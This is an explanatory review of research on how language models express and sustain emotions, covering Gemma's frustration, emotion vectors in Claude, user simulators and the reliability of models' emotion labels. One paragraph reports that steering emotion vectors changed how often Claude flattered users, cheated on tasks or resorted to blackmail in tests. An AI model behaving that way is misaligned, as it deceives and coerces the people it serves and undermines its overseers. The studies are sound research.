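Gemma's training as an assistant seems to be partly responsible for its frustration. Soligo and colleagues compared the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with their base models, which lack this training. They took responses in which Gemma had become frustrated, cut them off after 20 tokens and had each model continue from there. On the number puzzles, the finished Gemma became strongly frustrated in 6% of its continuations and its base model in 2%. The finished versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. The default character a model returns to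 therefore differs between companies, and for some models it includes a tendency to despair when things go wrong.

Soligo and colleagues also tried asking for the opposite emotion. They told Gemma that it was "naturally calm and centered" and added a reassuring sentence to every rejection. In three-turn conversations this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. The request for calm was only a few messages old and the user kept reinforcing it, so distance from the request probably doesn't explain those failures.

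Further training worked far better than the prompt. The researchers used *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model two answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They trained Gemma on 280 pairs, each with one calm and one frustrated response to a number puzzle. The share of strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across all the tests, including those unrelated to numbers. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses had failed to reduce the frustration.

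The trained model still had trouble recovering once a response had become frustrated. When Soligo and colleagues started it partway through an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more, about the same as for the base model. None of the models they tested recovered consistently. This is fairly direct evidence that emotional text tends to produce more of the same emotion, even in a model that would not have written the first part itself.

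The training weakened the model's internal signals of frustration as well as the frustration it expressed, even while the model was processing highly frustrated text. This is evidence that the model didn't just learn to hide frustration. Changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing all the layers, but changing only layers from 40 onwards did not, which suggests that the training affected more than the final wording. These results come from one model, and Google has since released newer ones.

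### Why a model has no mood to hold

Sofroniew and colleagues provide the closest look at what happens inside a model when it expresses an emotion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 emotion words. That makes about 205,000 stories. They recorded the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and calculated

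emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average across all the emotions

They then removed the directions in which the activations varied most on emotionally neutral text, to make the vectors less likely to reflect things other than emotion.

The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the activity along the emotion vectors also changed.

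To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from formatting tables to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ratings (−0.74).

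That could be a coincidence, so they repeated the choices while *steering* the model, which means adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change Claude's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely matched the original correlations (r = 0.85). Steering also made Claude write in the matching emotion, and the vectors influenced how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests.

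The vectors therefore help produce emotional behaviour, but they follow the current passage and aren't a lasting mood. A person who is furious about the oak can stay furious while listening to someone describe curtains, but Claude apparently has to recover the anger from earlier text.

If other models work the same way, the instruction and the chatbot's own angry messages compete in every reply with the user's good mood and any frustration from the task. The chatbot's default character also affects the reply. The researchers measured the vectors just before Claude replied to 12 messages that suggested different emotions, including one from a user whose colleague had stolen credit for a project and one from a user who said someone was breaking into their home. The "loving" vector was active in every case, which they connect with Claude's tendency to respond with empathy.

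## Are anger, sadness and disgust harder to hold than joy?

Language models largely lean positive when nobody requests an emotion, as developers often complain. They mostly don't when a prompt requests an emotion for a single reply. They probably do when they have to sustain the emotion over several turns, but the evidence for this is thin.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was tested in all three situations. With no requested emotion, it answered 16% of angry messages with anger. When a prompt named one of six emotions for a single reply, it expressed that emotion about 99% of the time. In the 20-round conversations of *Don't Get Too Excited*, two copies with opposite moods lost most of that difference in mood. The three tests used different checkers, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but the differences are large.

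### When nobody requests an emotion

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) examined how Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B reply to emotional messages. They started with 300,000 English Reddit comments, which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, labeled as neutral or as one of the six basic emotions. Almost half of the comments they kept were neutral. To add emotional examples, they had Qwen3-32B rewrite other neutral comments to express an emotion and compose about 60,000 new posts. The final collection has over 400,000 texts.

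No person labelled these texts, and some labels are wrong. For example, the paper's example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

Both models replied to messages from the collection's test set with no system prompt, with "You are very emotional", and with "You always remain calm and composed". Qwen3-32B then labelled each reply, and the researchers compared that label with the label of the user's message. The scores therefore show how often a model mirrored the user's emotion. They don't measure adherence, because no prompt named an emotion to express.

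The first number in each table cell is recall, the percentage of messages with a given emotion that received a reply with the same emotion. The second is precision, the percentage of replies with a given emotion that answered a message with the same emotion.

| Emotion | Qwen, no prompt | Qwen, "emotional" | Qwen, "calm" | Llama, no prompt | Llama, "emotional" | Llama, "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
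| Joy | 81 / 37 | 76 / 42 | 73 / 38 | 58 / 37 | 56 / 39 | 60 / 34 |
| Sadness | 56 / 50 | 95 / 15 | 51 / 43 | 49 / 50 | 82 / 15 | 51 / 44 |
| Fear | 40 / 81 | 48 / 60 | 32 / 75 | 37 / 78 | 50 / 62 | 42 / 72 |
| Anger | 18 / 62 | 9 / 43 | 6 / 60 | 16 / 59 | 20 / 48 | 14 / 54 |
| Surprise | 17 / 84 | 9 / 73 | 10 / 82 | 9 / 75 | 7 / 70 | 9 / 75 |
| Disgust | 14 / 88 | 7 / 88 | 3 / 89 | 8 / 80 | 6 / 84 | 7 / 83 |
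| Neutral | 83 / 64 | 21 / 76 | 84 / 58 | 88 / 59 | 33 / 64 | 83 / 60 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of replies expressing an emotion per message expressing that emotion. With no system prompt, Qwen wrote 2.2 joyful replies per joyful message, but 0.3 angry replies per angry message and 0.2 disgusted replies per disgusted message. Most of its joyful replies therefore answered messages that were not joyful.

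These ratios depend on how many messages of each emotion are in the test set, which is uncertain. The paper describes equal numbers of each, which would make overall accuracy equal to average recall. But for Qwen with no prompt, average recall is 44%, while the paper reports 59% accuracy. The recall figures are safer to compare because they don't depend on the mix of emotions.

An assistant that responds to anger with an apology is behaving as it should, so low recall for anger isn't necessarily a fault. The experiment also has no human comparison, so it can't show how often people respond to anger with anger.

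When told to be very emotional, Llama wrote 5.6 sad replies for every sad message and Qwen wrote 6.5, while anger, disgust and surprise stayed rare. Zhang and Zhong interpret this as excessive sympathy. If so, sadness may be the easiest unpleasant emotion for an assistant to express, because a sentence like "I'm so sorry you're going through this" can pass for sadness. That would help a chatbot told to be sad when its user is grieving, but not when the user has described nothing that calls for sympathy.

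The models already replied in a fairly calm, professional tone, and asking for calm changed little overall. However, it reduced Qwen's recall for anger from 18% to 6%.

### What the model registers and what it writes

The models may still detect surprise and disgust, even though these emotions are rare. Zhang and Zhong also trained *probes*, small classifiers that identify a text's emotion from a model's internal activations, and compared their results with the emotion the model named when asked. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was right 72% of the time and the model's own answer 51%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 81% and 79%. Some of the gap in small models may arise because the probes had learned from thousands of examples how Qwen3-32B labels emotions, while the models answered without any examples.

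The gap between recognising an emotion and expressing it is more relevant here. A model can represent two emotions in similar ways and still use one far more often in its replies. Joy and surprise lie close together in the probes' output, yet Qwen3-4B answered 81% of joyful messages with joy and only 17% of surprised ones with surprise.

Another probe predicted the user's original emotion from activations at different points in the reply, up to 400 tokens in. Anger and fear remained detectable the longest. Joy and surprise faded quickly, and disgust faded faster than anger. If models simply lost unpleasant emotions sooner, anger and fear should have faded before joy.

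But the probe tracked the user's emotion, not one the model had to express. The activations also reflect the reply written so far. If a model writes 300 tokens to calm an angry user, a probe can detect the user's anger from that soothing text. The result shows that information about the user's anger remains available, not that the model itself stays angry.

### One requested emotion, one reply

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, gave Llama 3.2 3B short descriptions of everyday events and told it to respond with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The descriptions contained no emotion words, and the events were split equally between good, bad and neutral outcomes. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. On a separate test set, 98.96% of the replies expressed the requested emotion.

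With so few failures, no emotion could have been much weaker than the rest. The test set had 480 events and six emotions, or 2,880 replies, of which about 30 failed. Even if all 30 were failures to express disgust, the model would have succeeded with disgust 94% of the time. If all 30 were instead angry replies to the 160 pleasant events, it would still have expressed anger successfully in 81% of those cases. The kitchen conversation also begins with a request for an angry reply to a pleasant event.

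In other single-reply tests, unpleasant emotions often did better than pleasant ones. Sadness did better than joy in Huang and Zaïane's early system, anger and fear did at least as well as joy when Schaaff and colleagues tested ChatGPT, and disappointment did better than contentment in Jafari and colleagues' study. Some of this comes from the choice of labels. An emotion can look hard to express when the list has several options of the same kind, such as joy among other pleasant emotions or disgust among other unpleasant ones.

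### Long conversations with simulated customers

No published experiment appears to have given one model each of the six emotions in turn and compared how long it sustained them. The closest large-scale evidence comes from *user simulators*, language models that play the human user so that developers can test another system. They have to complain, get impatient and reject bad answers. But they are usually given a task and a character, not a fixed emotion, so they mostly show which emotions models tend toward in a long conversation.

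*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. Politeness markers such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of the people's. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of the people's.

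Politeness isn't an emotion, and a furious customer can still write "please". The study's measure of reactions to errors is closer to the question. It combines three rates: turns with emotional words, turns with accusations and turns in which the customer tries something else. For each rate, the score is

closeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (model's rate + human rate)

GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns and people in 8.4%, which gives a score of 61 (100 × 16.8 / 27.5). On the combined measure, different groups of people scored 94 against each other. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to human behaviour, each scoring 88, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.

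The formula penalises too much emotion as heavily as too little, so a low score doesn't prove that a simulator was too calm. The published conversations include both kinds of error. When the agent retrieved the wrong booking, a human customer just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and suggested what to do next. In another conversation, GPT-4o wrote "Ugh, can't anything go right?" where the human politely admitted not having the order number. A count of emotional words would pick up GPT-4o's outburst but not the repeated "Wrong reservation", although many readers would think that customer sounded annoyed.

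Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more realistically on 50 of the tasks by telling it to push back, vary its tone and show frustration after errors, among other things. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on the same tasks. The share of turns with emotional words also fell, from 1.3% to 0.7%, when it should have risen. Without these instructions, the simulator had already matched the human rate of 1.3%. If each conversation had ten customer turns, the drop would be only from six or seven emotional turns to three or four in the whole experiment.

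Models write milder complaints than real customers do. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three months of activity by 200 people on Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. They asked models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict what each person would do next or write to customer service. Real customers were often strongly negative, while the models' versions were mostly neutral or positive. Typical words from real customers were "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up", while typical phrases from the models were "could you", "I would like" and "may I ask".

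The researchers removed content they classed as harmful, such as hate speech, so the real customers may have been even angrier than they appear in the data. The models only predicted behaviour from records, so this result shows a bias toward pleasantness but not whether that bias grows during a conversation.

Models show a similar bias in simulated chat rooms, where there is no customer or complaint. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) had eight models generate conversations between two or more characters with assigned roles and topics, then compared the messages with two collections of chats between crowd workers. Seven models were more positive than people in both collections, while OpenAI's o3 was more positive than people in one and indistinguishable from them in the other. DeepSeek-Reasoner was also less positive than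 the models not designed for reasoning. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, positivity rose as groups grew beyond five characters.

The scoring tool, VADER, adds up positive and negative words, so three mildly pleasant sentences can score higher than one. The prompt asked the models for two or three sentences, which may have raised their scores. The models also used fewer words of disagreement than people did, which is harder to attribute to message length.

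Some simulated customers are hard to persuade despite a pleasant tone. In *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models played customers in chats with a company's service agent. Of the real customers, 51% gave their contact details, compared with 80% of those played by Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and 6% of those played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes simulators for staying interested in the particular cases where the real customer lost interest, which is a narrower problem than being too nice. A simulator can therefore match the average mood of a group and still fail to reproduce the people who became fed up.

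A newer benchmark, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), gave each simulated customer a form of anger, fear, disgust, sadness or enjoyment to express for a whole task. Its scores measure how well the agent served the customer, so they can't show whether an angry customer stayed angry. If some customers calmed down, the agents had an easier test than the benchmark describes.

### Why joy might last longer

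Training is the most likely cause of the pleasant default. Bian and colleagues examined about 650,000 rated responses from two datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences. In both, highly rated responses were more positive than poorly rated ones, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to sound positive. This is only a correlation, and a response that solves the problem may be both better and more cheerful than a refusal. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) attributes simulated customers' long, overly formal messages to the same kind of training. But training doesn't make every model pleasant under pressure. Gemma, for example, expressed despair when given impossible puzzles.

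This explanation fits the difference between one reply and a long conversation. A clear request directly above the reply can override the default, but the default has more effect as the request loses influence. *Don't Get Too Excited* found that replies were more pleasant and calmer than requested. This suggests that anger and fear would weaken most, because they are both unpleasant and agitated. Sadness is already low in energy, so it would lose mainly its unpleasantness, while joy would lose mainly its excitement.

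A checker with six emotion categories would miss much of the weakening of joy, because joy covers almost the whole pleasant side of the list. Someone who goes from ecstatic to quietly content still counts as joyful, while someone who goes from furious to slightly annoyed may count as neutral, disgusted or sad. To compare joy and anger fairly, an experimenter needs to measure an emotion's strength as well as its category.

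Checkers that mistake disgust for anger can also make a chatbot seem worse at disgust than it is. If a chatbot expresses joy and disgust perfectly, but a checker recognises 90% of the joyful turns and only 60% of the disgusted ones, labelling another 30% of the disgusted turns as anger, the chatbot will seem much worse at disgust. If anger and disgust counted as one category, both figures would be 90%. The confusion is plausible, since anger and disgust almost overlap in Zhang and Zhong's maps and are close together in Wang and colleagues' model. But it can't explain the loss of valence in *Don't Get Too Excited*, because anger and disgust are equally unpleasant.

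A shortage of training examples is a weaker explanation. Among the natural Reddit comments in Zhang and Zhong's collection, 45,555 were joyful, 40,543 angry, 23,094 sad, 11,961 disgusted, 7,773 surprised and 6,794 fearful. Fear was the rarest of these emotions, yet with no system prompt both models mirrored it more than twice as often as anger. These comments are only a sample of Reddit, labelled by a model, and the full training data may have a different balance.

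Surprise may be rare in replies because it is brief. The surprise texts had a median length of 12 words, compared with 27 for sadness. A reply that opens with "Wow, really?" and continues with three paragraphs of advice will probably get another label. Surprise is even harder to sustain over a conversation, because it needs something unexpected. A chatbot told to stay surprised about a yellow kitchen would have to find something new and surprising in every turn, which would be hard for a person too.

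## Do a model's own emotion labels match what it wrote?

The chatbot in the kitchen conversation tagged all three of its replies "anger", including the one in which it admired the curtains. Nobody knows how common such mismatches are. No published study appears to have asked a model to write replies in a given emotion and tag them, then compared the tags with the judgements of readers who didn't know which emotion was requested. Researchers have instead compared models' labels with labels for a television script, with the tone of the models' writing and with their internal signals, and the results give little reason to trust the tags.

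### A plan or a reading

If the chatbot writes the tag "anger" before its reply, the tag is a plan for text that doesn't exist yet. The tag makes angry words more likely because it sits right next to the reply, but the reply can still turn out cheerful, in which case the tag already written won't match it.

When a model tags the emotion at the end of a reply, the tag can describe the finished text, but it may also have other sources. The model may write "anger" because the reply sounds angry, because the prompt requested it, or because every earlier message ended with that tag, and the tag alone doesn't show which. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the visible answer. If a model chooses anger in that reasoning, even a tag at the end partly repeats the earlier choice.

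Neither kind of tag directly measures an internal state. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude change with the current passage, so there may be no lasting mood to report.

Some evidence suggests that placing an emotion word before a reply changes the reply. In *EmoCharacter*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write lines for characters in *Friends* and measured how close each line came in meaning to the original. The average similarity rose from 0.230 to 0.289 when the prompt also supplied the emotion of the original line.

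*Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues, 2023) describes an early robot experiment that used labels written after the text. People sorted emotional pictures with a robot. When the two exchanged opinions, GPT-3.5 received the last two turns and chose happy, sad, fear, anger, surprise or neutral for the robot's face. It had no requested emotion to follow, so it was working as a checker.

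Of the 43 participants in the analysis, 23 preferred the game in which the face matched the label, 15 preferred a face with no expression and 3 preferred the opposite expression. The labels matched the emotion of the picture under discussion from 41% of the time for anger to 65% for surprise. These figures don't measure the labels' accuracy, because the robot could talk calmly about an upsetting picture and no person labelled the emotion in the robot's own turns. Users may not notice a wrong label. One participant thought the smiling robot was "feeling so sad that it was covering it by smiling".

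In newer systems, the same model writes the reply and labels its emotion. In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, for example, gpt-realtime-2 writes an android's reply and picks the facial expression the android shows while speaking.

### Which order works best?

*EmoCharacter* is the main experiment on the order of label and text. Feng and colleagues gave a model the start of a *Friends* conversation. The model had to write the next line, which belonged to one of the six main characters, and label it with one of the six basic emotions or "neutral". Some of the conversations were three-line exchanges that Wen and colleagues had assembled, and others were longer, averaging about seven lines.

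The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 in two sizes, and two models built for role-play (Doubao-character and Westlake 7B). Each model was tested without any information about the character and with each of two role-play prompts, RoleLLM and Chat-Haruhi, which describe the character and tell the model to imitate it.

The experiment used three orders:

- *Emotion first*: the model named the emotion it was "experiencing", and a second message told it to reply with that emotion.
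- *Together*: the model returned the emotion and the line in one structured message.
- *Response first*: the model wrote the line, and a second message asked which emotion it had attached to it.

The names are a little misleading, because in the "together" results the emotion still came before the line. Feng and colleagues also tried putting the line first and got similar scores in most cases. "Together" was also the only format in which the earlier lines of the conversation carried emotion labels, so the formats differed in more than order.

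The score gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct emotion is i and the model chooses j, the credit is

similarity(i, j) = e^(−2 × distance between i and j) / sum of e^(−2 × distance between i and k) over every wrong emotion k

The distances come from Russell and Mehrabian's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. If the correct label for a line is anger, a label of disgust gets 0.42 credit, fear 0.18, neutral 0.15 and joy 0.05. The credits go into an F1 score for each emotion, and the final score is the average of these F1 scores, weighted by how common each emotion is.

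GPT-4o scored lower when it had a character to play. On the short exchanges, its score fell from 0.484 without a character to 0.422 with the RoleLLM prompt and 0.423 with Chat-Haruhi. On the longer conversations, it fell from 0.467 to 0.419 and 0.433, respectively. With RoleLLM, the larger Llama 3 scored lower than the smaller one (0.356 versus 0.408).

A possible reason appears in the *transition matrices*, which give the probability that a character who expresses one emotion in a line will express each of the seven emotions in their next line. In the script, characters mostly return to neutral or keep the same emotion. When GPT-3.5 played Joey, it mostly labelled its lines neutral, joy or surprise, and rarely chose an unpleasant emotion.

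Feng and colleagues compared the matrices using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

divergence = sum of p × log(p / q) over all transitions

Here p is a transition's probability in the script, and q is its probability in the model's version. The divergence is 0 if the matrices are identical, and it grows when the model rarely makes a transition that is common in the script. For GPT-4o on the short exchanges, the divergence was 1.30 without a character, 1.67 with RoleLLM and 1.87 with Chat-Haruhi. Feng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on human preferences, or that the models follow the character descriptions too closely. Those descriptions stress good qualities. Joey's, for example, begins with "affable".

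The next table shows how much the order mattered for the two GPT-4o models.

| Model and prompt | Emotion first | Together | Response first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no character | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.454 |
| GPT-4o, RoleLLM | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4o, Chat-Haruhi | 0.419 | 0.423 | 0.390 |
| GPT-4o, no character, longer conversations | 0.456 | 0.432 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o mini, RoleLLM | 0.404 | 0.315 | 0.361 |

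GPT-4o is an exception. Excluding runs with more than 10% unusable answers, emotion first had the best score in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt on short exchanges, and in 12 of 19 on longer ones. Feng and colleagues set the 10% limit themselves but didn't always keep to it. Their main results include a score of 0.471 for Westlake from a run with 45.7% unusable answers. The ranking also changed with training. After the smaller Llama 3 was trained on part of the *Friends* data, its score with a role-play prompt was 0.499 with "together" and 0.454 with emotion first.

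These scores all compare the model's label with the label that human annotators gave the original line, so they don't measure whether the label fits the model's own text. When the model chooses the emotion first, the line it then writes can't affect the score. GPT-4o could choose "anger", write a cheerful joke and still get full marks if the sitcom character had been angry. The result suggests that asking for the emotion first is usually the best way to get the model to guess the script's emotion, but it doesn't show which order produces labels that fit the model's text.

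The guesses weren't very good either. Counting only exact matches, GPT-4o got an F1 of 0.34 without a character and 0.28 with Chat-Haruhi. A model that always answered "neutral" would get about 0.27 if the tested lines had the same mix of emotions as the whole collection.

In one part of the study, three graduate students compared the text of GPT-3.5's lines with the originals and scored how well the emotion suited the character, with 0.5 meaning as good as the original. The average was 0.38 without a character, 0.26 with RoleLLM and 0.27 with Chat-Haruhi. Role-play prompts therefore seem to have made both the labels and the emotion in the lines less fitting.

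### A label that never changes

Comparing the tags with the text can also mislead, because the two can agree even when the chatbot's tags don't depend on what it wrote. Suppose a developer requests anger, and the chatbot automatically prints "anger" after each of 100 turns. If raters find anger in 85 of those turns, the tags will agree with the text 85% of the time.

Kappa, which removes agreement due to chance, exposes the problem. The chatbot uses "anger" 100% of the time and the raters use it 85% of the time:

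chance agreement = (1 × 0.85) + (0 × 0.15) = 0.85

kappa = (0.85 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0

A second chatbot also expresses anger in 85 turns, but its tags vary. The table counts every tag as either "anger" or "not anger".

| | Always prints "anger" | Varies its tags |
|---|---|---|
| Angry turns tagged "anger" | 85 of 85 | 80 of 85 |
| Other turns tagged "not anger" | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% |
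| Kappa | 0 | 0.61 |

The agreement rates differ by only five points, but the second chatbot's tags would stop an animated face from scowling in ten of the fifteen turns where a scowl was wrong, while the first chatbot's tags never would. The second row of the table matters most to a developer who wants to use tags to detect lapses.

If a chatbot expresses the requested emotion in every turn, we can't test whether its labels track what it wrote. When raters find anger in all 100 turns and the chatbot prints "anger" 100 times, agreement is 100% but kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). The chatbot might be labeling each turn by its content or repeating the same label regardless, and only turns with some other emotion can show which. Tests of a single requested emotion usually have this problem, but *EmoCharacter* avoids it because the correct emotion changes from line to line.

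### Neutral answers and gloomy text

A model can also keep reporting calm while the text it writes grows gloomier. In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, read 15 sad news stories, one per round. Every third round, the models answered nine psychological questionnaires written for people.

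Depression scores typically rose over the first eight rounds, levelled off until about round 11 and then fell for several models. Scores for aggression, fear and jealousy stayed nearly flat, so the answers followed the sad content of the stories rather than worsening on every scale.

Xu and colleagues then compared the models' questionnaire answers with outside experts' assessments of the models' tone. In some models, the answers and the tone changed together. Others, which the researchers call "deniers", kept giving neutral answers while their text became clearly more negative. This is the closest published evidence of a model describing its emotion one way and writing another way. But a questionnaire covers a whole stretch of conversation, so it doesn't show how often a tag on a single turn would be wrong.

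The late fall in depression scores is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues call it "defensive numbing" and compare it with how people react to long stress. But the models lost track of earlier material during the long runs, so the researchers rebuilt each model's emotional context from its own self-reports and questionnaire scores. Later answers therefore depended partly on earlier ones, and the fall could come from this procedure. Fifteen rounds of neutral news would help separate the effect of sadness from the effect of repeating the questionnaires.

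Such scales can show that a model's answers change in a repeatable way when its context changes. They can't diagnose a model with depression, since depression questionnaires ask about things like sleep and appetite, and a model can only answer those questions by playing a person. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the next reply will sound sad.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount models' first-person reports. Models learn from human text full of descriptions of feelings, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. The book also cites an experiment in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts then partly lowered them. This pattern would be expected if the answers follow the prompt, whatever else they may reflect.

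### Ratings and internal signals

Even if self-reports don't reliably describe text, they might still describe something inside the model. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested this on eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was "right now", and asked separately about interest, focus and impulsiveness. They removed the questions afterward to keep them from influencing later turns.

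For each of the four states, they also built a probe from the difference between the model's activations under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad. They read the probe across the reply, before any question, and again just before the model gave its rating.

The ratings hardly followed the probe's reading of the reply. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, that reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading after the question explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the average happiness rating rose while the happiness probe's reading fell.

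The question itself typically shifted the probe's reading by 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message. A question about the reply's length rather than emotion shifted it just as much.

Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But they were poor at distinguishing one state from another. Only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state had a rating more closely related to that state's probe than to the other three. Larger models did no better.

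Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure something close to expressed emotion rather than a separate inner state. If so, the result is more relevant to self-labels, because the models' ratings poorly described replies they had just written. The test was still hard, because no one asked the models to express a particular emotion, so their moods probably varied much less than those of a chatbot that is furious in one turn and delighted in the next. Choosing between "anger" and "joy" is also easier than rating happiness numerically.

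*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that plain word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context, reproduce much of the evidence that models encode emotion concepts. A probe may therefore respond partly to emotional vocabulary, so a mismatch between a probe and a label doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

The framing of a question can matter in much larger models too. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, describes emotion probes that showed more joy and less sadness when a question was introduced as part of an interview by the company's welfare team. According to Anthropic's *claude fable 5* (2026), the technical report on the same model, its responses expressed doubt about such interviews and repeatedly included requests for the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal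 states.

### Questions that suggest the answer

A model's reading of an emotion can also depend on how firmly the question suggests one. Oram, Bhushan and colleagues studied this in *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026), using 1,195 dialogues between a help seeker and a supporter, each with a label for the help seeker's emotion. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B each wrote an exaggerated and a weakened version of that emotion.

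The same model then read the dialogue and answered a question about one of its versions. The mildest wording was "Is the seeker feeling existentially void?" A firmer wording began with "Looks like" and the firmest with "Clearly", and both ended by asking whether the model agreed. All three models disagreed less often as the wording became more insistent. Claude resisted the exaggerated versions best, but all three rarely rejected the weakened versions once the question suggested an answer.

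Oram and colleagues count agreement as a failure, which is too strict. Someone who is devastated is also upset, so a model can reasonably accept the weaker word. A psychologist who checked the versions judged them consistent with the original emotions. The decline in the disagreement rate is better evidence than the rate itself, because the dialogue and the suggested emotion stayed the same and only the wording changed.

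The study tests self-labels only indirectly, because the models were judging another person's emotion and never had to defend a judgment they had already made. Its findings are still a good reason to ask for self-labels neutrally. "Which emotion does your last reply express?" is a safer question than "That was an angry reply, wasn't it?" A system prompt that requests anger puts similar pressure on the model to label every reply as angry.

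### How to audit the labels

A useful audit begins with conversations in which the correct label changes, so that a chatbot that always prints the same tag can't do well. The auditor requests each of the six emotions and neutral, and scripts the user's messages in advance, making some cheerful, some angry and some plain. In some conversations, the request changes partway through.

The auditor then has the model write its replies in four ways: with no tag, with the tag first, with the tag last, and with the label given in answer to a separate neutral question. Comparing the tagged replies with the untagged ones shows whether tagging changes the writing. If a chatbot keeps expressing anger for longer when it writes "anger" first, the tag is helping it keep to the requested emotion, but that doesn't make the tag an independent check on the text.

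Next, several people label the emotion in each reply. They shouldn't see the tags or know which emotion the developer requested, since a rater who expects anger is likely to find it. Alsadhan's tests on model-written tweets suggest that trained classifiers are a poor substitute for human raters. The raters use the same list of emotions as the chatbot, and the auditor publishes how often the raters agreed.

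Shuffling tags between turns shows how much information they carry. In the earlier example, shuffling leaves agreement at 85% for the chatbot that always prints "anger" but lowers it from 90% to about 75% for the chatbot that varies its tags.

An auditor can also swap a tag or a reply to test whether one depends on the other. If the tag comes before the reply, the auditor changes it from "anger" to "joy" and has the model write the reply again. If the new reply is just as angry, the tag did little to guide it. If the label comes after the reply, the auditor keeps the request for anger, replaces the reply with a cheerful one, and asks for the label. If the label is still "anger", the model is repeating the instruction. Changing only the tags from earlier turns would show whether the model copies those instead.

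The auditor should report results separately for each emotion and turn number, along with how many replies missed the requested emotion and how many of those misses the tags revealed. If the tags reveal 10 of 15 misses, the rate is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 85%. With 100 of 150, the interval narrows to between 59% and 74%, if the turns are independent. A chatbot that misses the requested emotion in only 2% of its turns would need about 7,500 turns to produce 150 misses, so creating misses by replacing some replies by hand takes far fewer turns.

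## What helps a model hold an emotion?

Developers can repeat the request, store a mood outside the model, train the model, or change its internal activations as it writes. Repeating the request has the best evidence of working over long conversations, especially when the reminder includes a description of what has gone wrong. Changing activations often produces the right emotion in a single reply, but there is little evidence on whether the effect lasts.

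| Method | What the developer changes | Main cost | Longest conversations in the tests below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | Longer prompts, sometimes a second model to write them | 14 rounds |
| Stored mood | Numbers that software keeps and describes in the prompt | Extra model calls in every round | 12 rounds |
| Training | The model's weights | Training data and a training run | 8 rounds |
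| Steering | The activations during writing | Access to the model's internals, and worse text at high strength | One reply |

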